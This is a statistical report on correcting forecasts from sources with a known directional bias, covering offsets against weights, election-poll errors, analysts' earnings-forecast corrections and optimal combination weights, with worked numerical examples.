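# Correcting forecasts from sources with a known directional bias

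## What is a directional bias, and why does averaging not remove it?

Forecast correction uses a source's past errors to adjust its present forecasts. It removes the error that the source keeps making in one direction and leaves the rest of the forecast alone. The source can be a statistical model, a person such as a brokerage analyst who predicts a company's profits, or an organisation such as a polling firm that estimates a vote share or a laboratory that predicts when a technology will arrive. Economists and statisticians have worked on such corrections for decades, mostly in fields where outcomes arrive often enough to build up a long history.

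Some sources lean in one direction because they gain from it, and others do so from habit. Sometimes published forecasts lean because only optimists publish them. The usual advice for anyone who distrusts a single source is to average several. Averaging reduces some errors but not others, and a few lines of algebra show which.

### Error, bias and noise

The error of a forecast $f$ for an outcome $y$ is $e = f - y$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Much of the finance literature uses $y - f$ instead, which reverses the signs used throughout this report. A source's directional bias, $b$, is its average error over many forecasts. The rest of each error, $u = e - b$, is noise, which varies from forecast to forecast and averages to zero.

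Statisticians commonly score a source by its mean squared error, the average of $e^2$, which punishes large misses more than small ones. Substituting $e = b + u$ gives

$$E[e^2] = E[(b+u)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[u] + E[u^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. The last term, $\sigma^2$, is the variance of the noise, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. So mean squared error is bias squared plus variance.

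In an interview by Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important. He was concerned that people neglect noise, and he described measuring it by giving the same case to several insurance underwriters and comparing their figures. At one insurer, the executives expected about 10 percent variability and found about 55 percent. Unlike measuring bias, measuring noise this way doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

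### Ten sources with the same lean

Suppose ten sources forecast the same quantity, each with a bias of +6 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each source alone has a mean squared error of 36 + 100 = 136.

Averaging the ten forecasts partly cancels their independent noise, which pushes some up and others down, so the variance of the average falls to 100/10 = 10. The bias remains, because all ten errors contain the same +6 and so does their average. For $N$ such sources the mean squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2/N$, which is 46 for ten sources and 37 for a hundred. It never falls below 36, however many sources are added. Subtracting 6 from the ten-source average reduces its mean squared error from 46 to 10.

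| Sources averaged | Mean squared error, uncorrected | After subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 100 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 46 | 10 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |

Three corrected sources already do better than any crowd of uncorrected ones, however large.

An inexact correction can still help. Subtracting $c$ when the true bias is $b$ leaves a bias of $b - c$, and the forecast improves whenever $c$ lies between zero and $2b$. Subtracting 3, half the right amount, still lowers the mean squared error of the ten-source average from 46 to 19. But a correction with the wrong sign makes the forecast worse. Adding 6 leaves a bias of 12 and a mean squared error of 154.

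Real sources won't all have the same bias. Averaging their forecasts leaves the mean of their biases, which can be close to zero if the sources lean in different directions. Whether it is remains an empirical question. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a paper on why group estimates are often accurate, notes that averaging a large number of unbiased and independent estimates guarantees a good answer, but that the assumption of unbiasedness is the weak point. According to the paper, that assumption fails to explain the collective estimate in an experiment where laypeople guess the number of candies in a jar.

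### Shared errors in election polls

Election polls can share an error that averaging does not remove. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most reported margins of error imply. The paper then used a model to separate the error common to all the polls of an election from the scatter among those polls. The common error averaged about 2 points in races for senator and governor and about 1 point in presidential races.

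Polls probably err in the same direction because polling firms have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. A surprise in turnout therefore pushes all their polls the same way, and averaging more polls doesn't remove that error.

Across all the elections, however, these errors centre roughly on zero, with no lasting lean towards either party, so they are not a directional bias in the sense defined above. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues would have found a lean surprising, since pollsters have every reason to notice one and fix it. The polls of one race may miss by 2 points towards the Republicans and the polls of another by 2 points towards the Democrats. Nobody knows the direction beforehand, so subtraction can't remove the error, and neither can averaging, because the polls of a race share it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues instead recommend including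 the historical size of the shared error in the stated margin. Simply doubling the margin would be too crude. In the discussion beneath *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post that restates the decomposition, a reader points out that bias doesn't typically scale with sample size, whereas the reported margin does, and one of the 2018 paper's authors agrees that the factor of two is not a general rule.

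The polling study also shows that whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on which forecasts one pools. Its model gives no separate lean to each polling firm, so a firm that always runs a point too Republican appears there as scatter among polls. In that firm's record alone, the same point would be a bias. A correction for a source should therefore be based on that source's own record.

### The two analysts

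Hilary and Hsu (2013) use two imaginary stock analysts to argue for subtracting a known bias (*Analyst Forecast Consistency*, *Journal of Finance*). Analyst A's forecasts of a company's earnings per share are always 3 cents below the reported figure. Analyst B's forecasts are 2 cents too high half the time and 2 cents too low the other half.

B is better by the usual measures, with a typical miss of 2 cents against A's 3 and a mean squared error of 4 against A's 9. But a reader who knows A's bias can add 3 cents to A's forecast and get the exact number. Adding a constant can't improve B's forecasts, because B's bias is already zero and all of its squared error is noise. Hilary and Hsu conclude that investors should judge analysts more by the consistency of their errors (the standard deviation) than by their size, provided that investors can correct for a regular bias. Their evidence from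 share prices suggests that many do, institutional investors more than small ones.

The same argument applies to company managers, who forecast their own firms' earnings and gain or lose from what others believe about those forecasts. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) gives an example in which investors expect earnings of 50 cents a share, and a manager whose forecasts are always 3 cents below actual earnings announces 48. Adding back the 3 cents gives a forecast of 51, so the announcement is good news even though 48 is less than investors expected.

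The reader adds 3 cents regardless of why the manager's forecasts run low. The reason might be caution, or a wish to beat the forecast later. Hilary and Hsu argue that many analysts bias their forecasts downwards on purpose. In their account, managers find a low forecast easy to beat and give the analyst better access in return, and the better information makes the analyst's errors more regular. If they are right, a deliberately biased forecast can be more useful to a careful reader than an honest one. All this assumes that the source keeps the same bias once readers start correcting for it.

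### Offsets and weights

People who discount a source because "they would say that" often confuse two remedies, offsets and weights. An offset is the amount subtracted from a source's forecast to remove its estimated bias. A weight is a source's share in a combination of several forecasts, where the shares add up to one.

In the example of the ten sources, every set of weights gives a combined bias of +6. Weighting can reduce the bias only when some sources are less biased than others, and only by discarding some of the information from the more biased ones. The proper use of weights is to reduce noise, by giving more weight to sources whose noise is small and steady.

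Suppose a reader tries to handle analyst A's bias with weights instead of an offset, and weights A and B in inverse proportion to their mean squared errors. B gets 69 percent and A gets 31, and the blend has a mean squared error of about 2.8. If the reader had first added 3 cents to A's forecasts, the best weighting would have given A all the weight, and the error would have been zero. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets out two steps for combining forecasts, which are to eliminate the bias in each and then combine what remains. The paper takes the first step as done and deals only with the second. The standard formula for optimal weights, which the economists Bates and Granger introduced in 1969, also assumes that the forecasts are unbiased.

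### When subtraction works

An analyst can subtract a source's bias from its forecasts if the source has enough resolved forecasts, the bias is stable, and someone independent of the source measures the outcome.

A resolved forecast is one whose outcome is known, so its error can be computed. The average of $n$ independent past errors typically misses the true bias by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With noise of $\sigma = 10$, four resolved forecasts leave an uncertainty of 5, nearly as large as the bias of 6 being corrected, while twenty-five reduce it to 2. Hilary and Hsu therefore left out of their main tests any analyst with fewer than eight earlier quarters of experience. The same limit applies to polling firms within a single campaign. *Estimated house effects (biases of pre-election surveys from different pollsters)* (2020), a blog post, warns that a few polls are hardly enough to estimate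 a firm's lean, because each poll also has an error specific to the days when it was conducted.

Directional biases are less stable than one might think. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, return to the example that Bates and Granger used to launch the study of combined forecasts, in which two statistical methods predicted the passenger miles that airlines flew in each month of 1953. The better method had a mean squared error of 188, and averaging the two methods' forecasts cut this to 150. The averaged forecast was about 20 too low in both March and April, then too high in every month from May to December. Over the whole year it was too high by about 3.5 on average. Subtracting that amount, which nobody could have known in advance, would have cut the mean squared error only to 138. Liu and Vasnev instead corrected each month's forecast by half of the previous month's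 error, which cut the mean squared error to 103.

So the errors were partly predictable, but because they came in runs, a fixed offset misses most of the predictable part. A correction that follows the runs needs recent outcomes. In Liu and Vasnev's tests on a long-running survey of American economic forecasters, the gain from such a correction had largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead.

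Stock analysts come closer to a fixed bias. In Hilary and Hsu's data, a constant for each pairing of analyst and company accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in forecast errors, and adding the previous quarter's error raises this only to 20 percent. The regularity is real, but 19 percent probably overstates it, because fitting a separate average to thousands of short records explains some of the variation even in pure noise, as much as an eighth if every record had only eight quarters. Even without allowing for this, a reader could not remove most of an analyst's error by subtracting a constant.

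An election has an official count that no pollster controls, which is part of why Shirani-Mehr and colleagues could do their study. They point out that surveys normally lack such ground truth. When a source judges the outcomes of its own forecasts, its recorded errors may be small for reasons unrelated to skill.

Directional bias is especially hard to correct in forecasts about advanced AI, because many of them come from interested parties and few of the important ones have resolved. A company that raises money on what its systems might do has a reason to predict an early date for human-level AI. The same company may want to play down the dangers to legislators, or to exaggerate them if strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals more. Groups that campaign on AI risk need donations, and an academic who has spent ten years calling the technology overrated has a reputation to protect. Motive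 alone is therefore not enough to determine even the sign of the offset, and in the example above the wrong sign turned 46 into 154. A track record would ordinarily settle the question, but a forecaster may get only one chance to predict when AI will be able to do most human work, or whether it will cause a catastrophe, and the developer may have a say in whether the first of these has happened. Asking more experts is unlikely to help, because they read much the same papers and talk to one another, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share.

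## How is bias removed from analysts' earnings forecasts, and how much does it help?

Earnings forecasts are about as good a place to test bias correction as any. Listed American companies report their earnings every quarter, several analysts publish forecasts of each figure beforehand, and commercial databases hold decades of both. An analyst who follows one company for six years makes about two dozen forecasts of the same quantity that can be compared with the reported figures. The analyst has no influence over those figures, though the company has some.

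### Subtracting the average past error

The simplest correction is a running mean. Each time the company reports, a reader computes the analyst's error, averages all the errors so far, and subtracts that average from the analyst's next forecast. After $n$ resolved forecasts the estimated offset is

$$\hat b_n = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n},$$

and the corrected forecast is $f_{n+1} - \hat b_n$.

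Suppose an analyst's errors for a company so far are −4, −1, −3 and 0 cents a share. Their mean is −2, so the analyst has been 2 cents too low on average, and a new forecast of 120 cents is corrected to 122. If the company then reports 121, the new error is −1 and the running mean moves to −1.8. Correction helps only over many forecasts, and in this case it replaced a forecast 1 cent too low with one 1 cent too high.

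It can also do harm over many forecasts, because the mean of a few errors contains noise of its own. Subtracting an offset estimated from $n$ independent errors removes $b^2$ from the mean squared error but adds $\sigma^2/n$, so the correction helps only if

$$b^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

When the noise is 10, three past forecasts are enough if the bias is 6, but if the bias is 2 the reader needs more than twenty-five, which is over six years of quarterly reports.

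Readers also need to decide which kind of error matters to them before choosing an offset, because subtracting the mean error is best only for minimizing squared error. Suppose an analyst is 2 cents too low in seven quarters out of ten and 10 cents too high in the other three, when bad news comes late. The mean error is +1.6 cents, so subtracting the running mean lowers forecasts that are usually too low already. The mean squared error falls from 32.8 to 30.2, but the average miss grows from 4.4 cents to 5.0. Subtracting the median error of −2 cents cuts the average miss to 3.6 cents but raises the mean squared error to 43.2.

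### Fitting a line to forecasts and outcomes

An offset shifts every forecast by the same amount, which is too crude if the error depends on how high the forecast is. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a regression in 1969 that deals with this. A reader collects past pairs of forecast and outcome and fits a straight line through them,

$$y = \alpha + \beta f + \varepsilon,$$

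then uses $\alpha + \beta f$ as the corrected forecast. For an unbiased source the intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1. When the slope is 1 and the intercept isn't 0, the line does exactly what an offset does.

Suppose the fitted line is outcome = 10 + 0.8 × forecast. A forecast of 100 becomes 90, 150 becomes 130, 50 stays at 50, and 20 becomes 26. This source exaggerates in both directions. If its forecasts averaged 50, its mean error would be zero, so subtracting a running mean of its errors would change nothing, even though almost every forecast needed correcting.

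The mean squared error now has three parts:

$$E[e^2] = b^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

An offset removes only $b^2$, while the line also removes the middle term. If the forecasts in the example average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 10, the three parts of the mean squared error are 100, 16 and 100. An offset cuts the total from 216 to 116, and the line cuts it to 100.

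Those figures assume that the reader knows the bias and the line exactly. Estimating a slope as well as an intercept takes more data. With eight resolved forecasts (and normally distributed forecasts and noise), the estimated offset gives an expected mean squared error of about 131 and the estimated line about 135, so the simpler offset is more accurate. With twenty-five, the line is more accurate, with an error of 109 compared with 121 for the offset.

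Researchers usually get around the shortage by fitting one line to many companies. Eric So's *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (2012) did this for 51,591 company-years between 1980 and 2009, using the consensus forecast of annual earnings several months before the announcement. The slope was 1.054, about two standard errors above 1, and the intercept was clearly negative. Forecasts were too high by about 22 cents a share on average. In that sample, subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would therefore correct them nearly as well as the fitted line. But a pooled slope mostly reflects differences between companies that earn a few cents a share and those that earn several dollars, so it could be close to 1 even if analysts exaggerated the ups and downs in each company's earnings.

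A slope other than 1 doesn't prove that the forecaster is careless or dishonest. According to *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023), rational forecasters also fail the standard tests if they use regularisation, which means deliberately damping a statistical model so that it doesn't fit noise. The correction works in either case, as long as the pattern persists.

### A test on 12,902 earnings reports

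Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, tried the running mean on companies in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. They used quarterly earnings reports from 2010 to 2016, 10,776 for the S&P 500 and 2,126 for the Nasdaq-100. For each report they took every analyst's last forecast if it came at least 48 hours before the announcement. They required at least eight analysts per report and left out analysts forecasting the company for the first time. Their records began in 2004, so even the earliest corrections could use six years of history.

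Ban and Mansour kept a running mean of each analyst's forecast errors for each company, and subtracted it from that analyst's next forecast for the company. They then weighted the corrected forecasts using a regression that predicted the size of each analyst's remaining error from six variables, including the age of the forecast and the analyst's past accuracy after correction. Analysts with an above-average predicted error got no weight. The regression was always fitted to one quarter and applied to the next, so that no outcome could influence the forecast of it.

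They compared the result with the consensus, meaning the simple average of the uncorrected forecasts. The median columns below give the middle value of the percentages by which the miss shrank in each report. The average columns give the reduction in the total of all misses.

| Correction | S&P 500, median | Nasdaq-100, median | S&P 500, average | Nasdaq-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair offsets and weights | 20.9% | 27.7% | 16.7% | 23.9% |
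| Pair offsets alone | 14.7% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Weights alone | 2.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| One general offset, and weights | 14.5% | 19.8% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| One offset per company, and weights | 16.9% | 25.8% | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| One offset per analyst, and weights | 18.1% | 24.8% | 14.7% | 20.8% |

Measured by the median, removing bias reduced error far more than giving more weight to better analysts. Ban and Mansour conclude that analysts differ only modestly in skill but have large individual biases. The averages support this less firmly. For the Nasdaq-100, removing bias alone cut the total error by 12.8 percent, and weighting alone cut it by 12.1 percent.

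The gains are small in money terms. The consensus missed S&P 500 earnings by an average of 7 cents a share, so a 16.7 percent reduction cuts the error by about 1.2 cents, and the offsets alone cut it by about 0.7 cents. The gain from offsets roughly matches Hilary and Hsu's data, in which such offsets explained 19 percent of the variation, because making errors a tenth smaller makes their squares about a fifth smaller. The match is only loose because the two studies measure different things.

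In about a quarter of the reports, actual earnings lay outside the range of analysts' forecasts. Predicting those earnings correctly requires an offset, because a weighted average of the forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest.

Ban and Mansour also checked how well a reader would do by picking the closest analyst in hindsight. In more than half of the Nasdaq-100 reports, at least one analyst had forecast the exact figure. They take this to mean that the difficulty lies in identifying the right analyst beforehand. I would be wary of reading much skill into this result, because when many forecasts scatter around an outcome, one of them will land on it by luck.

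### Why a separate offset for each pairing?

A general offset is the average bias of all analysts, so subtracting it still leaves each analyst's difference from that average. If four analysts have biases of −4, −2, 0 and +2 cents, the general offset is −1 cent, and subtracting it leaves biases of −3, −1, +1 and +3 cents. This improves the first two analysts' forecasts but makes the other two worse. A separate offset for each analyst would bring all four biases to zero.

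Separate offsets are noisier because each is estimated from fewer errors. A general offset rests on thousands of errors, while the offset for one analyst and one company may rest on eight or twenty. The pair offsets still worked better in Ban and Mansour's data, which implies that the differences between pairs are large enough to outweigh the extra noise. They also worked better than offsets for each company, offsets for each analyst, and an even blend of those two.

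Some of the differences may only reflect scale. An offset of 2 cents is large for a company that earns 20 cents a share and trivial for one that earns 3 dollars, so a general offset in cents was bound to do badly. A general offset in percent would have been a fairer comparison, but Ban and Mansour don't report one. The rest probably comes from individual analysts' habitual leanings, because the results got slightly worse when Ban and Mansour tracked brokerages instead of analysts.

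Pair offsets would also matter less without the weights. If every analyst counts equally and all have covered the company for the same quarters, subtracting each analyst's own mean error changes the consensus by the same amount as subtracting the company's mean error. Individual offsets matter when analysts start or stop covering the company, or when the weights favour some analysts over others. Ban and Mansour used the weights in all their comparisons of offsets, so those comparisons show how pair offsets perform when about half the analysts may have zero weight.

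The paper describes individual bias as significantly bigger than general bias, but its S&P 500 results suggest a more moderate difference. Adding one general offset to the weights raised the median improvement from 2.6 to 14.5 percent, and replacing it with pair offsets raised it to 20.9 percent. The general offset accounted for about two thirds of the total gain by the median and about half by the average.

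In the 2004 study *Experts' earning forecasts*, analysts' average bias was so small compared with their typical error that subtracting it made no difference to the measured spread of errors. If a bias is a fifth as large as the noise, removing it reduces the mean squared error by only about 4 percent. The bias in the study also changed over time. It was strong in the early 1990s, nearly disappeared between 1993 and 1995, and grew again during the internet bubble, so a reader in 1993 who subtracted the average error of the preceding years would have overcorrected.

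Ban and Mansour tested their correction under more favorable conditions. Their analysts forecast large companies' earnings shortly before the announcement, so the misses were small, and the bias was fairly steady over the seven years. Some of their choices probably also make the correction look more effective than it is. To exclude likely data errors, they discarded reports in which the consensus missed by more than 50 cents, which are the reports that a shift of a cent or two helps least. They also used the members of each index as of 2016. Companies in the index by then had mostly done well, and such companies tend to keep beating forecasts.

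### Too low or too high?

Analysts' forecasts in Ban and Mansour's sample were mostly too low. Earnings fell short of the consensus in only 30.3 percent of S&P 500 reports and 27.8 percent of Nasdaq-100 reports. In So's sample, however, forecasts were too high by 22 cents on average. Correcting the forecasts in one sample in the direction that suited the other would have made them worse.

The samples cover different years, and analysts' bias has changed sign over the decades, but the forecasts also have different horizons. Ban and Mansour used the last forecast of a quarter's earnings, often only days old, while So used forecasts of a full year's earnings made months in advance. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, found that analysts' forecasts were too high by an average of about 3 cents one quarter ahead and about 38 cents two years ahead. An offset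 estimated from next-quarter forecasts therefore can't be relied on to correct the same analyst's forecasts for the year after next.

Even one quarter ahead, the average error in their data was positive. This may be consistent with Ban and Mansour's count of reports, because occasional large earnings shortfalls can pull the mean error above zero even when most forecasts are slightly too low, as with the analyst who was 2 cents low in seven quarters and 10 cents high in three. Ban and Mansour discarded very large misses, which removed many of the cases that would have raised the mean.

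### Predicting the error from company accounts

A running mean needs a history for the analyst and the company, but another family of corrections uses the history of similar companies. A researcher regresses past forecast errors on characteristics that were public when the analysts made their forecasts, such as sales growth, recent share returns or accruals (profits a company has booked but not yet received in cash). The fitted coefficients and a company's present characteristics then give a predicted error, which a reader can subtract from the forecast. If analysts have usually been too optimistic about fast-growing companies, a fast-growing company gets a downward correction even if it is new to the market.

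Mohanram and Gode used such a correction to improve estimates of the cost of equity, the yearly return that investors demand from a share. Researchers infer that return from the share's price and its forecast earnings, so optimistic forecasts make it look too high. An early version of their work, from 2009, is one of So's examples of what he calls the traditional approach, which he argues gives biased estimates.

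His argument takes a few lines of algebra. Write $x$ for a public characteristic of the company and $z$ for whatever else influences the analyst, such as private information or pressure to please the company's managers. With signs adapted to errors measured as forecast minus outcome,

$$y = px + \varepsilon, \qquad f = qx + rz + \eta,$$

$$e = f - y = (q-p)x + rz + \eta - \varepsilon.$$

Researchers see $x$ but not $z$. If the two move together, so that the expected value of $z$ is $kx$, regressing past errors on $x$ gives a slope of $(q-p) + rk$ instead of $q-p$. So's example of such a characteristic is the long-term growth forecast, because the incentives that distort an analyst's earnings forecast probably distort the growth forecast too. The direction of the distortion is unclear in advance, because an analyst might please managers with either a flattering high forecast or a low one that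 they can easily beat.

The algebra is right, but it matters less for correcting forecasts than for explaining them. Someone who sees only $x$ wants the expected error given $x$, which is $(q-p+rk)x$, and the regression estimates exactly that. The "bias" in the slope is useful information about $z$. It becomes harmful when $k$ or $r$ changes, because the old slope then describes incentives that no longer exist. This may well happen, since a study by So found that analysts' errors were largest when investors were most enthusiastic about shares, which is also when brokerages have most to gain from optimistic forecasts.

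His own method predicts a company's earnings from nine characteristics, including its previous earnings, accruals, dividends and share price, without using past forecast errors. The expected error is the analysts' consensus minus this prediction. If the prediction is 2.00 dollars and the consensus is 2.30 dollars, the expected error is 30 cents.

The gap between the consensus and the statistical prediction is a good signal of which forecasts are too high, but it overstates by how much. Subtracting all 30 cents would leave only the statistical prediction of 2.00 dollars and discard the analysts' information. In So's data, the consensus had a correlation of 0.778 with actual earnings, against 0.729 for the statistical prediction, and a regression of earnings on the two put weight on each, with more on the consensus. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the combined forecast in the example would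 be 2.21 dollars, and the right offset would be 9 cents.

Using the same nine characteristics for both, So then compared the two approaches. The gap predicted analysts' errors much more strongly than the traditional prediction did, with a t-statistic about three times as large. He also rebuilt two earlier versions of the traditional approach, from Hughes, Liu and Su and from Frankel and Lee, with their own sets of variables. Neither predicted errors once he controlled for a few standard characteristics. His cross-sectional model, which fits one equation to many companies at once, therefore beat the method Mohanram and Gode used, but he did not test it against their particular correction.

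The comparison with the nine characteristics wasn't quite even, because the gap, unlike the traditional prediction, includes the consensus forecast. A forecast that is unusually high for a company of its kind is suspect for that reason alone. Adding the consensus to the traditional regression would have let both methods use this information.

### Machine learning and the look-ahead problem

Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced So's straight-line equation with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by a series of cutoffs, such as whether the company's previous earnings were above a certain level, and predicts the average outcome of the cases in the same group. The trees differ because each is fitted to a random part of the data and uses a random selection of variables at each split. Unlike a straight line, a random forest can fit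 curved relationships, and van Binsbergen and colleagues found that actual earnings are a curved function of analysts' forecasts.

The inputs included past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, several measures of the national economy and the analysts' forecasts, which turned out to be the most important input. Including the forecasts solves the difficulty with So's gap, because the forest can keep what the analysts know and adjust only the part that is inconsistent with past data. A reader can therefore subtract the whole difference between the consensus and the forest's prediction.

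In the 2021 revision of the paper, the random forest's average error was about a tenth of a cent for quarterly earnings and not reliably different from zero at any horizon. Its mean squared error was lower than the analysts' at every horizon. Van Binsbergen and colleagues criticized linear models such as So's, which did worse than the analysts on new data, and argued that researchers had chosen the variables in those models after learning which ones worked.

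Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) raised a related criticism of the random forest in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*. A trading strategy that bet against the biases the forest identified had appeared to earn 1.54 percent a month beyond what standard risk factors explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this excess return to look-ahead bias, which arises when a test uses information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. The excess return disappeared when they removed that bias. They also found that linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the forest and produced better trading profits. *Expectations Matter*, a paper in *Management Science*, cites a corrigendum that van Binsbergen and colleagues posted in January 2025.

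Look-ahead bias is easy to introduce by accident, and So explains how share splits can do it. When a company splits each share into two, databases halve its earlier earnings per share to keep the series comparable. Companies tend to split their shares after doing well, so the adjusted figures for earlier years partly reflect later success, and a model can learn from that. To avoid this, So used unadjusted forecasts. He also treated a company's accounts as public only from five months after the end of each financial year.

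The running mean has a similar problem. A two-year forecast made last spring has no outcome yet, so this spring's offset can't include its error, even if a researcher working later has the complete data. At long horizons, the most recent usable errors are years old.

Corrected forecasts can be accurate even if a claim about trading profits from them is wrong, because markets may already have allowed for the bias in the published forecasts. The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *Expectations Matter*, which compared many ways of setting up a machine-learning forecast. Eighty percent of them failed to beat the analysts. The most accurate one beat the analysts consistently, although its lead has narrowed in recent years and is now largest for small companies. The best setup choices stayed much the same over time, which makes luck a less likely explanation for that lead, even though picking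 the winner after seeing all the results would normally exaggerate it.

The best machine forecast gained its advantage by correcting predictable biases in the analysts' forecasts. These biases related mainly to earlier errors, the level of earnings forecast and the share price. A running mean uses the earlier errors, and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression uses the forecast level. A reader could therefore make much of the same correction with a spreadsheet, though a straight line would miss the nonlinear biases. Investors seem to know about most of the bias already, since share prices largely reflected the corrections. The remainder took up to nine months to appear in prices.

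### When only some analysts are biased

All these methods use the size of past errors, which is a problem when a few analysts are heavily biased and nobody knows which ones or by how much. In *Robust Measures of Earnings Surprises* (*Journal of Finance*, 2019), Chiang, Dai, Fan and colleagues proposed another way to measure how good or bad a company's news was compared with what honest analysts had expected. They count the share of analysts who forecast too high and the share who forecast too low, because a few extreme forecasts can badly distort the usual measure, the consensus error.

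Suppose eight honest analysts forecast earnings of 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101 and 102 cents, and two others, who want the company's business, forecast 120. The consensus is the average, 104. If the company reports 103, it misses the consensus by 1 cent, which looks slightly disappointing. But eight of the ten analysts were too low and only two were too high. The fraction who were too low minus the fraction who were too high is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which indicates good news. If the two biased analysts had forecast 140 instead, the consensus would have been 108 and the company would have missed it by 5 cents, but the difference between the fractions would still have been 0.6.

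The count leaves out how far each analyst missed. That information is useful when every analyst is honest, but leaving it out helps when the size of a miss mostly reflects the analyst's bias. In tests on American shares, Chiang and colleagues found that the count predicted returns better than the consensus error did.

A reader can compute this measure only after the company has reported, and can't subtract it from a forecast because 0.6 doesn't convert into cents. Before the report, the nearest equivalent is to use the median forecast, which is 100.5 in the example whether the promoters say 120 or 140. Both methods depend on the biased analysts being a minority. If most analysts shade their forecasts downwards, most will miss on the low side in an ordinary quarter, so a reader would have to compare the measure with its usual level, which again requires a track record.

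## Should a biased source be corrected or given less weight?

A reader who knows the size and direction of a source's bias should subtract it and use weights only to reduce noise. A reader who doesn't know the direction can't subtract the bias, so the best remedy available is to give the source less weight.

### The best weights for two unbiased sources

Bates and Granger's formula for the best weights applies to two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity. Give the first forecast a weight $w$ and the second $1-w$. If their errors are independent and have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the variance of the combined error is

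$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2.$$

The minimum is where the derivative, $2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2$, equals zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

Each source's weight is proportional to one over the variance of its noise, so statisticians call these inverse-variance weights. If one source's noise has twice the standard deviation of the other's, it gets a quarter of the other's weight. The variance of the combination is $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is smaller than either variance alone. Even a poor source improves the combination a little if its errors are independent of the other source's.

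With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two errors, the formula becomes

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the better source gets all the weight. If it is 0.8, the better source gets a weight of 1.33 and the worse source gets −0.33, because the gap between the two forecasts now helps estimate the error they share.

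### What goes wrong when weights replace offsets

Hilary and Hsu's two analysts were an extreme case, because analyst A had no noise. Suppose instead that source A's forecasts are 3 too high on average, with noise of standard deviation 1, while source B has no bias but noise of standard deviation 2. Their errors are independent. A's mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10 and B's is 4, so A looks worse even though its noise is half as large.

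Weighting the two in inverse proportion to those mean squared errors gives A a weight of 0.29 and B a weight of 0.71. The combined forecast is still 0.86 too high on average, and its mean squared error is about 2.9. If the reader first subtracts 3 from A's forecasts, the weights depend only on the noise variances, which are 1 for A and 4 for B. A then gets a weight of 0.8, and the mean squared error of the combined forecast falls to 0.8.

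| Treatment | Weight on A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 4 |
| Equal weights, A uncorrected | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Weights from raw mean squared error | 0.29 | 2.86 |
| Equal weights, A corrected | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| A alone, corrected | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse-variance weights, A corrected | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An error of 2.86 is the lowest that any choice of weights can achieve here without an offset. Weights can remove A's bias only by discarding A, which is the more informative source. After correction, even a plain average of the two sources has a much lower error. In Ban and Mansour's median results for company earnings, offsets likewise removed far more error than weights did.

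The offset can be quite rough. If A has only one resolved forecast, the reader can subtract that single error from A's next forecast. A's mean squared error is then 2, since the forecast now contains the noise of both occasions. The best weight for A becomes 0.67 and the combined error is 1.33, less than half of what weights alone can achieve. (This assumes that the reader knows how noisy the two sources are.)

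The reader needs to know the direction of the bias. Suppose A is off by 3, but is as likely to be too low as too high. The average offset is then zero, the bias acts like extra noise with a variance of 9, and the weights of 0.29 and 0.71 are right. A reader who is 80 percent sure that A is too high should subtract 1.8 and give A a weight of 0.37, for an expected error of 2.5. At 95 percent certainty, the expected error is 1.6. A fairly confident guess about the direction therefore reduces the error only a little, and most of the improvement requires near certainty.

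### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Inverse-variance weights assume that the reader knows the variances. In practice, people estimate them from past errors, and the resulting weights often do worse than a simple average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) also found that weights from regressions did worse than the simple average in every case in a survey of American economic forecasters.

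Much of the explanation is that the best weights gain little and cost a lot to estimate. If one source's typical miss is a fifth larger than another's, the best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and they reduce the mean squared error by only about 3 percent compared with equal weights. Estimating $k$ weights by regression from $n$ past outcomes raises the expected mean squared error by a fraction of about

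$$\frac{k}{n-k-1}$$

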